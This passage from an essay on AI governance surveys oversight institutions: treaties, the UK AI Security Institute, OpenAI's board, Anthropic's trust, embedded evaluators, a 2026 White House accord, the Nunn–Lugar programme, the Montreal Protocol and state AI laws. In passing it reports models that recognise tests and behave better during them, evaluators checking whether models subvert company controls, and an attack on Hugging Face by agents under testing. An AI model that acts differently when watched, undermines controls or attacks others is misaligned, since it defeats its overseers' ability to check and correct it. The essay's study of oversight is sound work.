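In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that speculation about advanced AI serves the companies building it and an ideology popular among their owners. He says warnings of catastrophe make a product sound powerful, let the leading companies argue that only they are responsible enough to hold a licence, and distract from the harm AI does now. He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for a thought experiment, but not valid forecasts, because its authors write to entertain. He adds that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions of it against earlier cases.

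The argument that warnings about AI serve the companies building it is partly persuasive. A story in which the winner of a race controls the future can make people want to win, as *Superintelligence* may have done. But profit doesn't explain every warning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's president also helped to fund a super PAC that wants light regulation, which is hard to explain if fear of AI is so good for business. Even when a company does profit from a warning, the warning may be true.

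Grba's point about prediction is harder to answer for *AI 2027*, which states that accuracy was its priority. The point matters less for scenarios used to test plans. Suppose a government's plan for an AI emergency depends on the company reporting the problem promptly. A game in which the company hides the problem for two weeks to protect its share price reveals a flaw in the plan, even if the rest of the plot is absurd. The government could then require reports from outside evaluators as well, which would help in any crisis where the company preferred to keep quiet. Schelling read *Red Alert* in much the same way. Two governments on full alert have to work out who will stand down first, whether a mad general or a meteor caused the alert.

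Planners still have to make some judgement about probability, since they can imagine far more failures than they have the resources to prevent. A cheap precaution that helps in many scenarios is worth taking even if nobody can say which scenario is most likely, but an expensive one that helps in only a single elaborate scenario needs a forecast to justify it.

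## Building institutions that outlast their founders

A precaution that would help in many scenarios keeps protecting people only if someone maintains it after its original advocates leave. Most gains from politics, money and research don't last that long on their own. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the US government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the AGORA database of AI laws now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*. Funding stops when a donor loses interest, as the MacArthur Foundation did. Even useful knowledge can be lost. The Royal Navy learned in the 1790s that lemon juice prevents scurvy but later switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and British polar explorers were getting scurvy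 again in the early 1900s.

Part of Biden's work survived. His administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside a federal standards agency, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. The institute already had staff and agreements with AI companies, which the new officials could use for their own purposes.

An institution keeps an effort going by making it somebody's job. The staff need a mandate, secure funding, access to information, and authority to act on what they learn. A mandate is a written duty, preferably in law, so that they don't need a new political decision every time they act. Their funding is secure if the people they oversee can't cut it off. Access means seeing what they are supposed to judge, including things that others would rather hide. Authority lets them stop or punish something, or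 at least force someone else to decide. A body that lacks one of these may achieve very little. For example, a food inspector who can close any restaurant but can't enter the kitchen will often not know which restaurants are unsafe.

### The nuclear and biological treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. All other members give up the right to have them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments had founded in 1957. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has stricter terms, because it bans a whole class of weapons for every member, but it has no inspectors.

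| | NPT and IAEA | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons and check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Ban the development and stockpiling of biological weapons |
| Staff | About 2,500 | 4 |
| Yearly budget | More than €400 million | Less than $2 million |
| Access | Inspectors, cameras, seals and samples | Yearly declarations, which many members don't file |
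| Authority | The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council | A member can complain to the Security Council |

The IAEA's figures include its work on medicine and nuclear power. A little over a third of its budget pays for inspections and related checks. The BWC's four officials organise meetings and collect the declarations. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that the convention has a smaller budget than the average McDonald's restaurant.

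IAEA inspectors start from a country's own declaration of its nuclear material. They measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone moves it. They aim to notice if about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

This method could miss anything a country did not declare. Iraq was a member of the NPT and passed its inspections in the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. About 140 countries have since brought it into force.

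Better access doesn't give the agency power to punish. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the next year they asked to see two suspicious sites. North Korea refused. The agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Governments had more than ten years' warning from the inspectors but couldn't agree on an effective response.

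The overall record is still much better than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because the United States also protected its allies and pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon their programmes. But inspections probably made restraint easier, since a country that gives up the bomb wants evidence that its neighbours have done the same.

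The Soviet Union ran its secret programme while it was one of the three countries that kept the BWC's official documents. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government didn't believe them, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

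The lack of inspectors is only partly to blame for all this. A bomb programme needs large amounts of a rare material that inspectors can weigh, but a few cells of a pathogen can grow into a large stock within days, in the same tanks that make vaccines, so there is no biological equivalent of the 8 kg. Inspectors might still have had a good chance of noticing a programme as large as the Soviet one, which had whole factories designed for wartime production, but they would be much less likely to find a small laboratory.

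### Bodies inside governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their public release. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software. AISI has about £66 million a year, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

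AISI's weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI confirmed in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

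Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. It still wasn't secure, because the institution had needed political help to regain access required for its ordinary work. British ministers had lobbied for its return, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave some of the credit to a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

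Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company in California could still use a dangerous model internally without British approval. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also set standards for private testing firms and develop ways to verify international agreements. Foreign governments would find it harder to interfere with this work, since little of it depends on early access to models.

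AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries agreed to support the report after a summit in Britain in 2023, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report sums up the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. It makes no policy recommendations.

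That restraint makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to support the same report. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. It can help them judge when the evidence is strong enough to act on. But companies don't have to disclose their secrets for the report, so it relies mostly on what they and outside researchers choose to publish. It also has no authority over any government, and each new edition needs political support.

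Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official powers, shows what people can achieve with almost no resources. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) reports that, with the equivalent of one full-time employee for one year, the group helped create a bill on the well-being of future generations, began an inquiry into long-term policymaking, pushed Parliament to set up a select committee on risk, and grew to 75 members.

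The list comes from a book that one of the group's coordinators contributed to, and the pandemic had given Parliament other reasons to study risk. Even so, the group was probably worth one salary if it only slightly raised the chance of a parliamentary inquiry into extreme risks. Its gains were less secure, because the bill hadn't become law when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and such groups cease to exist at every dissolution unless members register them again.

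In the same book, Tyler John and William MacAskill attribute governments' short-sightedness to uncertainty about the future, psychological bias, changing preferences and the pressure of elections. They suggest research institutes focused on the long term, official assessments of how laws would affect future generations, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative house to represent future generations. Only the legislative house could have the power to block laws, and it is the proposal politicians are least likely to adopt, because it would take power away from them.

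### OpenAI's board

OpenAI had an unusually strong mandate for a technology company. A non-profit board controlled its commercial arm and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, whose returns the company had capped. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days, the staff revolt described earlier made the board agree to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

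The board had full legal authority but didn't control the resources it needed to exercise it. Microsoft supplied most of the money and computing power and offered to hire everyone who left. If the staff had gone, the company would have had almost no employees. The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The directors then gave the public very little explanation, which made it harder for employees to support them.

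It isn't clear that the dismissal was a good decision or that it had much to do with safety. A law firm reviewed it and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The episode showed that a board's formal right to overrule a company may have little effect if everyone the company depends on can leave.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. After critics objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, it changed the plan. Under the version completed in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake of about 26% but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general also obtained commitments that directors would put the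 mission ahead of profit in safety decisions and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model.

The foundation still has considerable formal authority. But almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so most of the people who would have to overrule the company were also running it. The foundation's power to halt a release is also of limited use, since it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

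State officials have more independence, since OpenAI's employees can't end a state's lawsuit by threatening to work elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". His office had negotiated the restructuring a year earlier.

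### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees' only shares in the company are a special class of stock that lets them choose some of its directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. They are supposed to balance the interests of the public against those of investors. Anthropic must also give them advance notice of certain important decisions.

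The design avoids one problem of OpenAI's old board, because trustees who disagree with the company can replace directors gradually instead of suddenly dismissing the chief executive. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a rule Anthropic included in case the experiment went wrong. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, the split of votes between the founders and the new investors matters a great deal.

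The Trust is not known to have opposed Anthropic's management on an important question. In February 2026, it didn't prevent the company from weakening its promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. If they tried to stop a profitable project, they would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors, because Anthropic's researchers could leave and its suppliers of computing power could offer them jobs.

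### Evaluators inside the companies

Boards and trusts depend on what managers tell them. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, are outsiders who work inside a company and observe its work directly. Earlier evaluators had much less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal and calls for formal arrangements to guarantee access. When METR's parent organisation tested GPT-4 in 2023, it said a reliable judgement would require tests on the final version.

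Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model isn't enough either. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its systems. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it. Apollo argues that a final test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

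Anthropic went further than OpenAI in carrying out the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models.

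METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company may remove information in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Only METR has these terms. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

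OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will have six weeks to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

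The evaluators have considerably less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that the evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that nobody has set standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

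The rules on publication are a compromise, as the account of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026, blogging as thezvi) shows. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups without being forced to, but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

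Employees who fear for their jobs may not tell evaluators much. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attribute their firing to the way they communicated with outside evaluators. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if the company is right, the firings may discourage other employees from taking concerns to evaluators.

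Some evaluators depend more than others on the companies they evaluate. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can withstand losing a company's goodwill. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is in a weaker position. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

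The evaluators' main power is to publish. Their findings can embarrass a company and give regulators evidence, but the company still decides whether to stop training. Judged by the four properties, METR has good access and secure funding in its work with Anthropic, but it has little authority and its mandate depends on an agreement with the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The idea is that if one layer fails, another may catch the problem.

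The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 are a precedent, and they left each company to decide what counted as compliance.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. OpenAI counts its four evaluators towards its commitments.

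These deadlines make the accord easier to check. By February anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor sees anything important, because each company chooses its own auditor and negotiates the terms.

### Capture, drift and false reassurance

The people an institution oversees have strong reasons to influence it. In regulated industries, officials may come to depend on companies for information, friendship and future jobs, and start to see problems as the companies do. Economists call this capture. AI evaluators are especially exposed to capture because they can't work without the companies' permission. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial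 independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

Such an arrangement can fail badly, as it did with credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one. The agencies gave their highest rating to many investments that soon became nearly worthless. Independent funding removes part of an evaluator's incentive to be lenient, and a public body that assigns evaluators to companies would remove more of it. Companies can still threaten to refuse evaluators access unless a law requires them to grant it.

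Drift is a slower change, in which an institution keeps its name or staff but stops serving its original purpose. OpenAI began as a non-profit that planned to share its research freely, and became a company seeking a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 and narrowed its focus. A precise mandate makes drift easier to notice, but it can also prevent useful changes. For example, rules written for chatbots in 2023 wouldn't have covered a swarm of agents that attacks another company.

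A weak institution may even do harm by making people feel safer than they are. A clean report from poor inspectors should hardly reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and inspectors would find the flaw half the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 0.09/0.99, or about 9%.

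Suppose also that the company fixes every flaw the inspectors find but relaxes its other precautions after a clean report, so that any remaining flaw is twice as likely to cause a disaster. With good inspectors, the chance of a remaining flaw is 5%, but because the flaw is twice as dangerous, the overall danger is the same as with no inspectors. With poor inspectors, the chance is 9%, and the overall danger is almost twice as high as with no inspectors. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why evaluators should publish what they couldn't check. Apollo made the right to do so an essential condition of its agreement with OpenAI.

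The number of evaluators matters for the same reason. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The security specialist Jacob Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience. He thinks that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and that nobody should take their silence about what they hadn't reviewed as a good sign.

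### Strengthening an institution after a shock

Defenders of weak institutions reply that it is easier to strengthen an existing body than to create one in a crisis. The IAEA is their best example. When Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the agency already had inspectors, laboratories and a treaty with more than 100 members. Governments could concentrate on giving it better access, and the Additional Protocol, which did this, was ready six years later.

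The response to ozone depletion is another case. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) credits a small group of persistent scientists with the warning that led scientific societies, and later international organisations, to react. In 1985, governments agreed on a convention that required no cuts in the chemicals responsible. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica that year, and in 1987 the same diplomatic process produced the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts.

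By 1992 the world knew that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly twenty years, but this shock did not make the treaty stronger. Members negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Bush administration argued that inspectors wouldn't catch determined cheats and might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. A shock gives reformers an opportunity, but they still need a method that works and the consent of the countries or companies that could block it.

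The incidents of 2026 have led to several attempts to strengthen AI oversight. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain plans to amend its legislation and prepare for AI incidents. California has passed laws for validating AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. If legislators take up such a bill after a worse incident, they will probably build on existing practices. Evaluators who have spent a year inside Anthropic could tell them what an auditor needs to see. If auditors have instead spent the year approving whatever the companies showed them, Congress may write that practice into law.

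## Three cases in which ideas, money and state power can be told apart

On 19 November 1991, a physicist from Harvard told two senators how a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons. Six days later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to help pay for securing and destroying them. That vote is documented well enough to ask who supplied the ideas, the money and the authority at each step, and what would probably have happened without them. One can ask the same about the treaty that protects the ozone layer and about American state laws on frontier AI, though the fight over the state laws isn't finished.

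### The Nunn–Lugar programme

The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons in 1991. When it broke up that December, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world. Many Soviet weapons experts went unpaid for months, and American officials feared that someone would sell a bomb or the knowledge of how to make one.

Philanthropic money arrived long before the crisis. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation, began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. Its president, the psychiatrist David Hamburg, funded research at American universities, exchanges between American and Soviet scholars, and meetings where the scholars got to know members of Congress. Those members included Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the Republican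 senator Richard Lugar. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation whose staff worked on ways for the two powers to secure and reduce their arsenals together.

Nunn recognised the danger without a foundation's help. He visited Moscow shortly after hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, and came home worried about who would control the weapons. With Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, he proposed spending part of the defence budget on humanitarian aid and help dismantling weapons. But polls showed that Americans opposed aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

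Meanwhile Ashton Carter and three colleagues at Harvard had finished a Carnegie-funded study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991). It explained how revolution, secession or chaos could break the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons, and recommended American assistance. Carter later recalled that they had no audience among people in power. Hamburg found him one by arranging the meeting with Nunn and Lugar on 19 November. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and several who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their minds. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December.

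More than the study changed between the two bills. Lugar had joined, which made the proposal bipartisan, and he and Nunn presented it as defence rather than foreign aid. Soviet visitors had also been asking for help in Washington. One, a deputy minister, told senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons. An American arms control expert later told a researcher that "none of this would have happened without Russian involvement." Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar law passed without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

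The value of that speed depends on how soon the work began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the law let the Pentagon use up to $400 million from its existing budget, but this meant taking money from other defence projects, which the Pentagon was slow to do. A few months' delay in passing the law therefore seems less harmful.

Carnegie kept helping after the law passed. In March 1992 it subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by four senators, and Congress then broadened the programme. William Perry, a Stanford professor whose research Carnegie had funded, became defence secretary in 1994, and Carter oversaw the programme as one of his assistant secretaries. Their careers support Allan Dafoe's view that much of the value of research comes from preparing people for government.

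By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads, 82% of its target, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). It had also destroyed 33 submarines and improved security at 24 weapons storage sites. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for around two dozen bombs. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996.

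Some of this would have happened anyway. Russia couldn't afford to maintain all its old missiles, and arms treaties required it to scrap many of them. Ukraine also received security assurances and reactor fuel in return for its weapons. An early critique from the Cato Institute complained that the programme had done little to destroy weapons and had spent money on other things, including housing for former Soviet officers. But the armed forces were supposed to house officers before discharging them, so missile units couldn't easily close until their officers had somewhere to live. The programme probably made the most difference to weapons and uranium that someone might have stolen, but nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

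The programme also depended on Russia's consent, and much of its work there wound down after the agreement governing that work expired in June 2013. By then, US agencies were spending around $1.65 billion a year on this kind of work worldwide. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the programme now helps more than 30 countries.

State authority was the hardest of the three to replace, because no foundation could have paid for the programme or sent American contractors into Russian missile bases. The idea was easier to replace, because Nunn's and Lugar's aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The foundations' most distinctive contribution was giving experts, senators and Soviet officials eight years to get to know one another, which nobody could have arranged in a week.

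### The Montreal Protocol

Losing the ozone layer would have caused many cancers and damaged crops worldwide, but nobody has shown that it could have ended humanity, so it is relevant to existential risk only by analogy.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. They were safe to use because they hardly react with anything. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his new colleague Mario Molina began to study what happened to them in the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which already funded Rowland's laboratory, paid for the work. They realised that CFCs would drift upwards until they met sunlight strong enough to break them apart. This would release chlorine (Cl), which destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

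Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in June 1974. Other scientists were already studying chlorine from rocket exhaust, so someone else would probably have made the connection within a few years.

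DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called for more research and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. Many American consumers stopped buying aerosols without waiting for that evidence. SC Johnson, a large manufacturer, gave up CFCs in 1975, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

Then progress stalled. It was easy to find another propellant for hairspray, but substitutes for refrigerators would have cost several times as much as CFCs. DuPont largely gave up looking for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected further regulation. Scientists' estimates also became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16.5%, but in 1984 it predicted only 2–4%. That year the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental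 Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act, and the agency agreed to a timetable for deciding on new rules.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The British government had paid for measurements there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. No model had predicted so large a loss, and researchers didn't confirm that chlorine from CFCs had caused it until after governments had negotiated the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said that the talks didn't rely on the ozone hole because its cause was still unconfirmed, though it did bring publicity.

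DuPont changed its position in stages. In September 1986 it accepted international limits on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. DuPont still opposed going further. Three senators reminded its chairman of the old promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere too. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

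The threat of regulation therefore came before DuPont changed its position. The company may also have feared rules that applied only in the United States and helped its European competitors, or hoped to profit from the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up. Once it had decided to, its chemists made the treaty cheaper to comply with, and governments could set stricter limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

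Bostrom's public-good problem was much milder here because the United States would have gained from acting alone. The EPA estimated that American cuts would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country followed.

In this case scientists can estimate what the measure achieved, because they can monitor the gases and know the chemistry. In one simulation by American atmospheric scientists, uncontrolled growth in CFCs destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

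### How far the ozone analogy holds

Ozone negotiators had to deal with only about two dozen significant producers of CFCs. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems and depend on even fewer chip suppliers. But the analogy is poor for pathogens, because a growing number of people can work with them, often using ordinary equipment.

Finding substitutes is a bigger problem. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it. Customers for advanced AI want the capability, which is also the source of the danger. A company might offer narrower systems that do much of the same work, but a competitor could profit by offering more capable ones. A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack has no harmless substitute. For some dangerous virus experiments, however, scientists may be able to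 learn the same thing from a weakened strain, and a regulator could require them to use one.

Anyone with the right instrument could measure the ozone above Antarctica. Evaluators can test whether an AI model finds software flaws or deceives them, but they can't measure the chance that a future model will escape control. The ozone layer also thinned gradually, so governments could start with a modest treaty and tighten it as the evidence improved. An existential catastrophe might give no comparable warning.

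Countries also had little strategic reason to cheat, since secretly making CFCs gave them only slightly cheaper refrigerators. Secretly building the most capable AI might give a country a military advantage. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can regulate a profitable technology before the science is settled, but it is weak evidence that they would do so when the technology could give them power over rivals.

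### State laws on frontier AI

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Some of its provisions came from earlier research. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2023 he and colleagues at several universities and AI companies discussed how regulators could identify risky models by the amount of computing used to train them, and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. President Biden's executive order that October set its reporting threshold at the same number, and Wiener put it in his bill. The safety plans the bill required resembled the frameworks that METR and Anthropic had helped to develop.

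Donors were also involved. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. California requires lobbyists' employers to list the bills they work on but not what they spend on each, so nobody can say exactly how much either side spent.

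Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto since about 1980, so his decision was effectively final.

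Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders check companies' claims. Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before Newsom signed it that September.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

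| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
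| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |

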